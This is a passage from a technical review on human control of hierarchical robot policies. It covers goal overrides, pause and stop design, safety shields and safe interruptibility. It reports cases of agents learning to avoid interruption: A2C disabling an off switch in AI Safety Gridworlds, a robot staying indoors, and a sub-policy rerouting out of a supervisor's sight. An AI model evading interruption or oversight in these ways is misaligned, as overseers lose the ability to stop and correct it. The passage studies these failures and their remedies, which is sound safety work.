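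This comparison favours a hierarchy, but much of it concerns the upper level. The accuracy score measures whether the command was right, and a correct command can still produce the wrong movement. The spoken correction also isn't strictly a goal override, because it passes through a learned model that may misread it. The condition in which an expert typed the commands directly is more relevant. Shi and colleagues report that the action model then worked almost flawlessly, but the expert was choosing commands that seemed likely to succeed, not testing whether the robot would abandon what it was doing.

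Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, widened the range of commands that a person can use. Their policies accept six kinds:

- whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot"
- subtasks, such as "reach for the carrot"
- simple motions, such as "move left"
- a path for the gripper, as a series of points in the camera image
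- the position of an object or place in the image
- combinations of these.

The training data came from a collection of real robot recordings with about 38,000 task labels. Software divided each recording into subtasks and located the objects and the gripper in it, and a language model then wrote nearly two million matching commands. During training, each frame came with a command picked at random from those that fitted it.

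In the first experiment, a person acted as the high-level policy. She could interrupt the robot at any time, type a new command and click on the image to mark a position, but had to wait at least 2 seconds between commands so that she couldn't steer every movement. The tasks included unusual heights, spatial relations such as "the pot on the left", and objects whose names never appeared in the training data. Success was close to 100% when she could use all six kinds of command, and lowest when she could use only task labels. Among single kinds, simple motions worked best overall, while positions and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects.

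This is good evidence that a wider vocabulary makes a learned sub-policy easier to direct. It is weaker evidence about a single override, because the person could try again when a command failed. If each command independently had a 70% chance of working, at least one of three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of the time. The person was also helping the robot finish its task. The training commands for any one frame all described the movement in the recording, so the policy learned several commands for the same behaviour from that state. The two instructions with different actions that *ReSteer* adds are closer to what an override requires.

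In the same paper, the robot's response to a motion command depended on its situation. When told to "move left" with an empty gripper, it typically moved left and down, towards an object it could pick up. With something in its gripper, it tended to move left and up, towards a container. When told to open the gripper near a container, it might first move above the container. Chen and colleagues point out that this often helps, since the robot fills in sensible details. It could be dangerous, though, if the person wants the arm out of the way. For example, a supervisor who enters "move left" to clear a path for someone might send the gripper towards a box on that side.

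A limited vocabulary can also prevent a planner from correcting a mistake it has recognized. In another experiment, an off-the-shelf vision-language model acted as the planner and could issue only subtask commands. The task was to put a screw on a plate, but when the planner issued "grasp the screw", the robot picked up a corn cob. The planner recognized the mistake and had the robot release the corn, but the only relevant command it had left was "grasp the screw". The robot picked up the corn again, and then a mushroom twice. Average progress through the tasks was 64% when the planner could use only subtask commands, and 84% when it could also use other kinds, including motions and positions.

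The warehouse supervisor would be in the same position if her screen offered only the robot's three goals. She might see at once that the robot had misinterpreted "return to the dock", but all she could do about it would be to select "return to the dock" again.

### What training by imitation limits

The action models in these studies learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. They received no pseudo-reward for reaching the current goal, and most were never trained to recover from being partway through a different task. Their failure rates therefore can't be used to estimate those of a sub-policy trained by reinforcement learning.

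Learned sub-policies could follow changed goals better or worse than these robots do. Reward hiding, combined with goals that change at random moments, would give a sub-policy direct practice at what these robots find hard. But a sub-policy that also receives the task reward might learn to disobey, which a policy trained only on demonstrations has no reward for doing. Sub-policies probably also need training data that pairs the same state with different goals.

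Some of the remedies come closer to reinforcement learning. *DeRail* trained the policy on only the corrected runs that succeeded, which uses success as a crude reward. π0.5 then followed 57.1% of early changes in the CALVIN test without the correction, up from 23.3%. Its success in the middle range, which the extra training did not cover, rose from 5.8% to 23.8%. The internal RL experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues is closer to hierarchical reinforcement learning, but its frozen lower network had also learned by predicting recorded actions.

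The failures in these studies are direct evidence that learned sub-policies can fail to follow a changed goal. They don't show that any sub-policy worked against the person who changed it, since none of the studies first established that a sub-policy had its own objective and then tried to override it. The failures fit simpler explanations, such as a strong association between a scene and a movement.

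### How many successful trials would be enough?

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt about the failure rate. If each override fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With no failures in 20 trials, the number Shi and colleagues ran per task and method, it would be 14%. With none in 10, the number Fang and colleagues ran per instruction in their real-world tests, it would be 26%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At a true failure rate of 1%, a supervisor who overrides robots ten times a day would see a failure about every ten days.

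Results with some failures are even less precise. In one of *DeRail*'s real-world settings, the corrected policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91% for its success rate. Chen and colleagues ran over 650 trials of their steerable policies, but divided them among three sets of experiments and many conditions, so the total doesn't establish a low failure rate for human commands in particular.

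The same formula applies when there are no successes. π0 completed none of its 240 late changes in the CALVIN test, so the upper bound on its success rate there is about 1.2%. This bound assumes independent trials, but the 240 runs used only 20 arrangements of the objects. If the arrangement largely determined the result, the runs would provide little more information than 20 independent trials.

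A bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose the warehouse operator follows the design of *ReSteer* with the robot's three goals. There are six possible changes from one goal to another, so testing each at 10 moments, with 10 runs per moment, takes 600 runs. If none fails, the average failure rate over these conditions is probably below 0.5%. But only 10 of those runs test a change from "fetch a box from the yard" to "return to the dock" as the gripper closes on a box, so the bound for that case is still 26%.

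## Does a paused sub-policy stop safely and resume correctly?

A supervisor who can't rely on a sub-policy to follow a new goal can still pause the robot at the action gate, which works whatever the sub-policy has learned. But the robot may be moving or carrying something, so what happens next depends on whether the gate sends no action, repeats the last action, holds the robot's position or starts a stopping routine.

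### Four kinds of pause

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second when the supervisor presses pause. If the gate sends no action, some motor controllers keep following the last command, while others switch off the drive after a short time without a new one. With the drive off and no brakes, a robot that loses 0.3 m/s every second to friction rolls another 3.75 metres.

If the gate repeats the last action and the actions are wheel speeds, the robot keeps driving and covers 15 metres in a ten-second pause. But if the actions are target joint angles, as they are for many robot arms, repeating the last one keeps the arm still.

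A robot told to hold its position can't stop on the spot. Braking at 2 m/s², it travels another 0.56 metres after the pause begins. If the controller's target is the point where the pause began, it then reverses the robot by the same distance, possibly into someone behind it. The controller should instead hold the robot where it comes to rest.

A stopping routine, or interruption policy, can take account of the robot's condition. A braking robot tips forward if its deceleration exceeds

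g × b / h

where g is 9.81 m/s², h is the height of the centre of mass and b is its horizontal distance behind the front wheels. With the box held low, b might be 0.3 metres and h 0.6 metres, which gives a limit of 4.9 m/s². With the box raised in front of the robot, b might be 0.15 metres and h 1.2 metres. The limit is then 1.2 m/s², so the usual braking would tip the robot over. A good routine would brake at perhaps 1 m/s² and accept a stopping distance of 1.1 metres.

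A robot that balances on two wheels has a harder problem. Suppose its weight is concentrated one metre above the axle and it is leaning forward by 1 degree when the gate locks the wheels. While the lean is small, it grows as

lean after t seconds = 1° × cosh(3.13 t)

where 3.13 is the square root of 9.81. The robot leans 11 degrees after one second and is on the floor within two. It also falls if the motors switch off, or if the gate repeats the last wheel speed, because balancing takes constant correction. To stop safely, the robot must first drive its wheels slightly ahead of its body so that it leans back, then slow down, and then keep balancing for as long as the pause lasts.

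A pause must therefore stop this robot's task while it keeps balancing. This is easy if a separate controller below the gate does the balancing. If one learned network does both, the gate can't block the task without also blocking the balancing, so the stopping routine must be able to balance the robot.

Engineers can also train a stopping routine instead of writing one. A trained routine might handle more situations, but the supervisor would again be relying on a learned policy to do what its name suggests. Learned policies often failed to do so in *DeRail*'s test of "remain still".

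### What the machine-safety standards require

Safety standards for machines distinguish stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, a manufacturer's support page, gives these definitions:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators, such as motors, immediately. The stop may be uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on during a controlled stop and cuts it once the machine is at rest.
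- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on.

The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines. IEC (2021) published the current edition, 6.1, and IEC (2026) still included it in the complete series in July. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, reports in *IEC 60204-1 ED7* that a seventh edition is in draft.

A category 0 stop would make the balancing robot fall, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed would drop its box. A category 1 stop only delays the fall and the drop until the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop keeps the robot balanced and the gripper closed, but the motors can still move, so people nearby depend on the controller to keep working. Repeating the last wheel speed isn't a stop in any category.

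The current standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose two parts both date from February 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop, and others on position holding and on limits to stopping time and distance. The normal stop is the closest to a supervisor's pause. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes it as a new requirement, for occasions such as the end of a shift. The robot should stop without accidentally releasing its load, and having this function should discourage everyday use of the emergency stop. Both parts became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026.

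IBF Solutions also lists how reliable each function must be by default. A protective stop, triggered by a device such as a light curtain, needs performance level d, while an emergency stop needs only the less demanding level c. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this by trial with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, a method with no obvious counterpart for a learned stopping routine. The rate covers only failures of the stop function, so a stop that never fails could still tip the robot over.

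The standard covers only part of the warehouse robot. ISO (2025) excludes mobility hazards when a robot arm is part of a driverless truck. The arm could therefore meet Part 1 even if no one has assessed how the base brakes.

### What can go out of date during a pause

Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025), which covers complete installations, includes a clause on unexpected restart and an annex on restart interlocks. A restart interlock keeps a stopped machine from moving again until a person resets it. A person therefore controls when the robot resumes, but the sub-policy's next action may still be wrong.

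After the supervisor resets the robot and the software resumes the sub-policy, the sub-policy computes its next action from the current state, the stored goal and, in some designs, a timer and a memory. A pause can cause problems with each of these inputs.

The state may be one that the option was never meant to handle. Sutton and colleagues don't discuss pauses, but their definitions help to explain the problem. They think it natural to assume that an option can continue only in states where it could also have started:

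{ s : β(s) < 1 } ⊆ I

The designer then has to define the sub-policy only for the start states I, because the option always ends when the robot leaves them. But the software checks the termination condition after each action, and the state can change during a pause without any action. If the robot is outside I when the software resumes by requesting the next action, the sub-policy acts once in a state where it is undefined. The software should therefore check the termination condition before the first action after a pause.

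A neural network makes this mistake harder to notice because it outputs an action for any input, even an unfamiliar one. A learned termination condition may also fail to detect that the state is unfamiliar.

The stored goal may be out of date when the sub-policy resumes. If the goal is a position on a shelf, it is wrong once the shelf has moved. In the system built by Vezhnevets and colleagues, the Manager sets a direction of travel instead of a position, and the same direction leads somewhere else if a person has pushed the robot aside during the pause.

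It also matters whether an option's timer stops during a pause. Suppose an option has a limit of 60 seconds and the supervisor pauses it after 40 seconds, for ten minutes. If the timer keeps running, the option ends as soon as the robot resumes, but if the timer stops, the option has 20 seconds left. Stopping the timer makes sense if the limit is meant to detect a stuck robot, but not if it reflects something outside the robot, such as a gate that closes at a fixed time. HiTS uses timed subgoals, so if the countdown stops during a pause, the agent could reach a moving platform after the platform has left.

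Sutton and colleagues allow for options whose actions and endings depend on everything that has happened since the option began. A recurrent network is a learned example, because it carries a memory from each step to the next:

m ← f(m, x)

where m is the memory and x the latest observation. If the software freezes the network during the pause, m still describes the moment before it, perhaps including a speed of 1.5 m/s although the robot is now at rest. If the network keeps running while the gate blocks its actions, m instead records commands that have no effect.

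A simple speed controller shows why this can be dangerous. Suppose the controller adds up the difference between the intended and actual speeds over time, and drives the motors harder as the sum grows. During a ten-second pause with an intended speed of 1.5 m/s, the sum grows by 15 metres, and the robot lurches forward when the gate opens. A recurrent network could learn to behave similarly. Clearing the memory prevents the lurch but also erases useful information, such as which shelves the robot has already checked.

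Software that queues actions in chunks also has to empty the queue. Otherwise the robot resumes with up to half a second of movement that it computed before the pause.

### Resuming with a box in the gripper

Suppose that under "sort boxes" the robot carries each box to a shelf and sets it down at a position the sub-policy stored when the option began. The supervisor pauses the robot one metre from the shelf with a category 2 stop, so it keeps holding the box. A colleague then moves the shelf 80 centimetres to the left. Five minutes later, the supervisor presses resume.

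If the robot continues, it drives to the stored position, extends its arm over the empty space and opens its gripper. The box falls, even though the gate and the interlock worked and the sub-policy pursued the goal it had. A sub-policy that locates the shelf by camera at every step might correct itself if it was trained with shelves that moved. But it might still fail, like the robot in *LIBERO-PRO* that grasped at the empty spot where the salad dressing had been.

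The software could instead end the option and let the high-level policy choose again based on the current state, but few options would be available. "Fetch a box from the yard" requires an empty gripper, and the robot may never have practised docking while holding a box. The only remaining option would be "sort boxes", provided its start states include one with a box already in the gripper. When this option starts again, the sub-policy looks up the shelf's position again. If it gets the position from the camera, it places the box correctly, but if it uses a map that nobody has updated, the box still falls.

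The most cautious choice is to return to a safe state first. The robot lowers the box to carrying height, backs away to a marked spot, clears its memory and timers, and takes new images before choosing an option. It then starts from a state much more like those in its training. But the colleague may be standing behind it, so the return needs its own checks. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, a person steered the robot back to an acceptable state. SwitchVLA learned to back out by itself, but it succeeded in only about half of the simulated trials where the instruction changed during contact.

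If returning takes 20 seconds and clearing up a dropped box takes ten minutes, continuing saves time on average only when the chance of a drop is below 20/600, or about 3%. The chance is probably below 3% after a two-second pause with nobody near the shelf, but probably not after a five-minute pause with people working around it. Any risk of injury would greatly lower the threshold.

The experiments on changed goals provide only indirect evidence about resumption. The policies in *DeRail*'s CALVIN test started partway through a movement, much as they would after a pause and a reset, but they also had a new goal, so their low success rates don't show how well they would have resumed the old goal. A direct test would pause a robot at random moments, move an object in half the runs, and compare all three ways of resuming with runs that had no pause.

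### Safety layers below the high-level policy

Designers can also add a shield, a layer that checks every action, including the first ones after a pause, and replaces any that are dangerous. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider a human stop mandatory for every real-world use of reinforcement learning, but don't think it makes an agent safe on its own. They say a shield must be able to detect a violation from the current state and action, and some action or sequence of actions must lead back to safety.

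Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022), in *HiSaRL*, designed a shield for a simulated cleaning robot around a Lyapunov function, a mathematical tool for showing that a system settles at a target. The function V gives a number for each state x, measured relative to the target, and must satisfy three conditions:

- V(x) = 0 at the target
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else
- V(xₜ₊₁) < V(xₜ) at every step.

V can only fall, like the height of a marble rolling down into a bowl. A robot that starts where V is below some constant C therefore stays in the region where V is below C, which engineers call the region of attraction.

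A search algorithm plans a chain of subgoals whose regions overlap and contain no known obstacles. The robot heads for the next subgoal while the shield monitors the region around the last one it reached. If the robot leaves that region without entering the next, the shield switches the robot's target back to the subgoal it last reached.

This is an automatic return to a safe state, but it depends heavily on learning. The robot returns under the same learned controller that let it stray, and V is a neural network that the researchers trained on that controller's movements. They tested five of these networks on 200,000 recorded steps each. The share of steps that broke the conditions ranged from zero to 0.3%. At the robot's ten steps a second, the worst network would break them about once every 34 seconds. Most of these lapses would probably be harmless, but the argument that the robot can't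 leave the region holds only if V falls at every step. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their function gives no verifiable guarantee, because they don't assume the robot's dynamics are known.

They also added noise designed to push the robot off its path, in a setting where the robot would hit a cat if it strayed more than 30 centimetres. With errors of up to 4 centimetres in the controller's input alone, the robot stayed within 15 centimetres of the path. With errors in the input to V as well, the first collision happened when the noise was 4 centimetres and affected 60% of the steps.

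The framework assumes that obstacles stay still, so it wouldn't cover the colleague walking past. It includes a learned policy that adjusts the path when laser scans don't match the map, which might help with a moved shelf.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses learned models for safety. One predicts the next few states and another classifies states as safe or unsafe, and the agent uses both to choose safer subgoals and movements. This protects people only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

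A shield without learned parts appears in a study of simulated power grids by Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. At each step, a learned high-level policy proposes to disconnect one line or do nothing. The shield simulates the proposal one step ahead and calculates the load on every line as a fraction of its thermal limit:

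executed action = the proposal if every predicted load is at most 0.98, and no action otherwise

The lower level of this hierarchy is the shield, so the study doesn't test any learned sub-policy. Malik trained the controllers on a small grid and tested them with a forced line outage, in 20 runs of up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
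| Single policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The single policy with a shield had an average peak load of 1.14, well above the limit, even though Malik describes safety as an invariant that holds however good the policy is. This is probably because the shield checks the proposed action but not the substitute, which is to do nothing. If an outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing can leave it overloaded. The guarantee therefore assumes that doing nothing is safe and that the simulation is accurate.

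Another weakness is that the shield looks only one step ahead. A shield that simulated the warehouse robot's next 0.02 seconds would not detect a collision until the robot was 3 centimetres from the shelf, but the robot needs 56 centimetres to stop. The shield would have to check that the robot could still stop in time after the proposed action. Malik proposes longer simulations as future work.

The controller also ran on other grids without retraining. On one unfamiliar grid, it survived 190.2 of 200 steps on average, with an average peak load of 0.84 and 0.1 vetoes per run. On a much larger grid, it survived all 200 steps, with a peak of 0.87 and 10 vetoes. Malik attributes this to the architecture, but a comparison on the large grid gives little support for that:

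| Controller on the large grid | Average steps survived | Average peak load | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Safety filter only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy only | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchy with safety filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

A single policy with no protection did almost as well as the full system, so these runs don't show that the shield was necessary. The evidence is also preliminary, since Malik uses five runs per result by default and the preprint still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures. The shield's rule carries over to a new grid without training, but only if the operator has an accurate simulator of that grid.

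## Do interruptions during training change what each level learns?

If a robot keeps learning while it works, stopping it can harm its later behavior even when the stop itself succeeds. The stopped run becomes training data for the high-level policy, the sub-policy or both. If a stopped fetch looks like a failed one in that data, the robot will fetch less and less often, even though fetching is as useful as before.

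### The robot that stayed indoors

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so the robot gets no reward. Going out therefore yields an average reward of about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in and sort. The rewards were right and the person was right to step in, but the robot learned from the shutdowns as if they were part of the task.

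This robot lacks safe interruptibility. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not bias what it learns in the long run, so that it ends up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again. Aiming for this makes sense only if the reward function is already correct, as in the rain example, where the designers still want the boxes. When a person stops a robot because its behaviour is bad, the designer may want it to learn from the stop, which is why Saunders and colleagues penalised blocked actions in their Atari games.

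Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. Their interruption scheme is a triple ⟨I, θ, π_INT⟩, which they compare to an option:

- I gives, for each situation, the probability that it calls for an interruption, for instance because someone has pressed a button.
- θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys such a call at time t.
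- π_INT, the interruption policy, supplies the actions during the interruption, such as braking.

If π is the policy that the agent is learning, its actual behaviour is a mixture:

behaviour(a | s) = θₜ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a | s)

The test for bias supposes that all interruptions stop at time t, then compares the total reward π is expected to earn from then on with what the best possible policy would be expected to earn from the same situation. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is a sequence θₜ rising to 1 for which the gap between these totals shrinks to zero. A weaker version requires only that the long-run average of the gap shrinks to zero.

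The probability θₜ that the agent obeys a stop at step t starts below 1, so the agent ignores some stops early in training. If it obeyed every stop, a person who always stopped it at the same place would prevent it from ever learning what comes next. One schedule that works is θₜ = 1 − c′/log t. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent obeys 86% of stops after a thousand steps and 93% after a million. A smaller c′ brings these figures closer to 100% but slows exploration. The agent makes a new random draw at every step, so if the supervisor holds the button down, it will mostly stop but occasionally keep moving, which would be unacceptable in an emergency stop.

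The theorems therefore concern bias in learning and don't show that a stop command works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" differently, to mean that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where an action gate sits. A robot with a perfect gate could still learn to stay indoors, and a robot that is safely interruptible in the theorems' sense could have a broken stop button.

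### Two states and two learning rules

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show how the bias arises. The discount factor is 0.5 and the agent starts in state s₁. In s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂. In s₂, action a earns 1 again, but an interruption can force the agent to take b, which earns 0.

Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always taking b is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8. Now suppose that interruptions take effect in s₂ at least half the time. Even if only the first visit to s₂ is at risk, always taking a is worth at most

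1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

and later interruptions reduce this further. An agent that maximises the reward it actually collects will therefore take b and stay in s₁, where nobody interrupts it. If the interruptions ceased for good, its policy would still be worth 1.8 when 2 was available, so the gap of 0.2 never closes.

Q-learning avoids this. Its target for taking a in s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × max Q(s₂, a′), which uses the value of the best action in s₂, whatever the agent did there. That value is 2, so the target is also 2. When the agent is forced to take b, Q-learning correctly updates the estimate for b in s₂ and changes no other estimate.

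Sarsa, a closely related on-policy method, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If an interruption forces b in s₂, then a′ is b, and the low value of b lowers the estimated value of going to s₂. Sarsa therefore learns values that include the effect of interruptions, and b ends up with the highest value in s₁. Orseau and Armstrong instead draw a′ from the agent's own policy, even when the interruption policy chose the actual next action. They prove that Sarsa with this change is safely interruptible, as Q-learning is without any change.

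Both proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often while its exploration gradually fades. The agent stores its values in a table, not a neural network. Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker property for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns in every deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be given the property. Option-critic trains its sub-policies this way, so the theorems don't cover it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a one-hour shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, for which the agent should prepare by leaving its work in good order.

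Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Q-learning result from interruptions to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including limits that depend on the policy. They show that a policy satisfying the equations Q-learning tries to solve is optimal for the environment without the changes. Methods that score a whole policy by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, do adapt to the changes. Being on-policy or off-policy doesn't determine whether a method adapts, because the modified form of Sarsa is on-policy but doesn't adapt to interruptions.

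Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores changes to its actions also fails to detect and avoid damage to itself. If one of the warehouse robot's motors could no longer carry out some commands, the robot should take that into account.

### An off switch in a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction with two deep reinforcement learning agents. In the test, an agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step, for at most 100 steps. The short route goes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and trapped until the episode ends. The agent can also take a longer route and press a button that disables the interruptions. A trapped agent finishes with about −100, so pressing the button gives a higher reward on average.

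A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theorem predicts. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps from 20 random starts and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The result is encouraging because both agents used neural networks, which the proofs don't cover. But the grid was tiny and neither agent had a hierarchy.

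Rainbow's result also depended on a detail of the software. When the interruption replaced the agent's proposed "left" with "up", the learning update had to use "up", and the researchers had to change their code to make it do so. An appendix to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the reason. If the record keeps the proposed action a, the agent learns from altered transition probabilities:

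T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if the safety rule allows a, and Σ ρ(ã | s) T(s, ã, s′) otherwise

where T holds the true probabilities and ρ is the rule that picks the substitute ã. A blocked action then appears to have the effects of its substitute. If the gate stops the warehouse robot at the yard entrance, for example, the robot would learn that driving forward there leaves it where it is. Recording the executed action removes this error.

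Leike and colleagues also restricted Rainbow to single-step updates. Rainbow normally sums rewards over several steps, which makes learning partly on-policy because the sum depends on the actions that followed, including forced ones. The high-level policy in a hierarchy makes one update per option, so it probably has the same weakness.

Another of their tests shows how an agent can do worse by ignoring changes to its actions. The agent could drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earned it 5 points but made it move at random most of the time afterwards. Rainbow drank the whisky because it learned the value of the best policy as if it could still follow that policy. With Sarsa's update, the same agent learned to walk around the whisky. The warehouse robot's training data therefore need to mark which fetches the supervisor stopped and which failed because of a worn gripper, since,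 of these, the robot should learn only from the second.

### The same stop in the high-level policy's data

Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers one learner whose actions last a single step. The following calculation illustrates how their reasoning might extend to two levels, but it is not a published theorem.

Suppose that "fetch a box from the yard" takes 4 steps and pays 1 on the last, while "sort boxes" pays 0.5 at once. The episode ends after either. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the high-level policy prefers it. The supervisor now stops half of the fetches after 2 steps, for reasons that have nothing to do with the task, and the software records each of them as an option that ended with no reward and nothing to follow. The estimate for fetching falls towards

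0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3645

which is less than sorting pays. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate drops below 0.5 after about ten fetches on average. The high-level policy then prefers to sort. Even if the supervisor never stops another fetch, the estimate recovers only slowly, because the robot now fetches only when it explores. Stopping any share of fetches above 31% would eventually have the same effect.

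Interruptions can affect what the high-level policy in this example learns, even though it uses the SMDP form of Q-learning, which is off-policy. This method is off-policy only with respect to the choice of the next option. The reward, duration and final state in each update still depend on how the current option ran. A fetch has different effects if the supervisor stops it halfway, whereas braking in a single-level agent has the same effects whether the agent or the supervisor chose it.

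The remedy is to cut the record at the stop and continue from the estimated value of carrying on with the fetch from there. After 2 steps, the fetch has 2 left and pays 1 on the second, so carrying on is worth 0.9. The update's target is then

0 + 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729

and the estimate doesn't change. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, a wiki article, describes the general idea as updating after any interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected.

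The value has to be the value of continuing the option from the state where the stop took effect. If the software instead uses the value of the best option that could start there, it may leave out the value of the delivery, because a robot that already holds a box can't start a new fetch. If a person has carried the robot back to the dock, the record should not continue from there.

The remedy also requires some fetches to run to the end. If the supervisor stopped every fetch after 2 steps, the robot would never find out whether 0.9 was right, so any error in it would persist. Orseau and Armstrong let the agent ignore some stops for the same reason.

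Pausing and resuming can cause a similar bias. If the supervisor pauses a fetch for 10 steps and then lets it finish, the reward comes on the 14th step and is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.254. If she does this to half of all fetches, their average value falls to about 0.49, which is again less than the value of sorting. The software can avoid this by not counting the paused steps.

A goal override requires two records. If the supervisor changes the goal from "fetch" to "return to the dock" halfway through, the software should end the fetch record there and start another for docking. Otherwise, it will count the outcome of docking as an outcome of fetching.

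### Learning from every step of an option

Sutton and colleagues developed a more general remedy, intra-option learning, for a different purpose. They wanted an agent to learn more from the same experience. Instead of one update when an option ends, the agent makes an update after every step, for every option that would have chosen the same action in that state:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ U(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

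U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)

U(s′, o) is the value of arriving in s′ with option o still running, as in option-critic's update, except that here the agent always picks the best new option if o ends.

In the fetch that the supervisor stops after 2 steps, the correct values for continuing are 0.729 at the start, 0.81 after one step and 0.9 after two. The update targets are 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for the first step and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the second, so neither step changes an estimate that is already correct. The supervisor's stop then makes the robot brake, which the fetching sub-policy would not have done there, so this step doesn't update the value of fetching. It can still update the value of any option that would have braked. The software needs no special rule for interrupted runs as long as it records the executed actions and doesn't treat a stop as the option's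 own ending.

Sutton and colleagues proved that these estimates converge to the correct values whichever options the agent runs, as long as it takes every action in every state infinitely often. In their four-room grid, an agent learned accurate values for the doorway options without ever selecting one, even though it took only random single moves, which is a greater disturbance than a stop.

However, their proof requires each option to have a fixed, deterministic sub-policy that depends only on the current state. A learned sub-policy changes during training and often chooses at random among several actions, which makes it harder to say whether it "would have chosen" a given one. The method also doesn't cover options with a timer or a memory. For these, Sutton and colleagues think the agent may have to learn from whole runs, in which case interrupted runs have to be cut by hand.

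### What the sub-policy learns from a stop

Even if the high-level policy's data are correct, the sub-policy may learn the wrong thing from the same stop. Suppose the fetching sub-policy gets a pseudo-reward of 1 for delivering a box. It can drive through the yard, which takes 4 steps, or behind the shelves, which takes 6. The discounted values are 0.9³, or 0.729, for the yard and 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, for the shelves, so it should use the yard. If the supervisor stops half of the runs through the yard and the software records them as failures, the estimated value of the yard route falls to 0.3645, and the sub-policy learns to go behind the shelves.

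The high-level policy still chooses fetching, because a return of 0.590 is higher than the return from sorting. The supervisor's screen shows the same goal as before, but the robot now takes a route on which nobody stops it. If she stopped it in the yard because that is the only part of the route she can see, the robot now travels out of her sight. This is the same effect as in the two-state example, but one level down, and a badly kept record is enough to cause it.

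Off-policy learning can prevent this too. Sutton and colleagues give each sub-policy a subgoal value g(s′) for the state in which its option ends, and train it by Q-learning with the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) while the option continues, or r + γ g(s′) when it ends

All eight doorway sub-policies were trained in this way while the agent moved at random, and the learned values approached the correct ones. A supervisor's stop should therefore do little harm if the software doesn't record it as an ending with a subgoal value of 0. Sub-policies trained on-policy don't have this protection, and A2C's behaviour in the off-switch test suggests that they can learn to avoid interruptions.

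The bias can also affect a learned termination condition. In option-critic, for example, if stops near the yard entrance lower the estimated value of continuing a fetch, the robot may learn to abandon it just before reaching the entrance.

The most damaging mistake in handling an override is to calculate the pseudo-reward from the wrong goal. Suppose the supervisor replaces "fetch" with "return to the dock", and the sub-policy docks as instructed. If the software still calculates the pseudo-reward from the high-level policy's original choice, the sub-policy receives nothing, because it delivered no box. Over many overrides, training would teach it that docking under the goal "return to the dock" earns no reward. The pseudo-reward has to change at the same time step as the goal.

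### Relabelling interrupted runs

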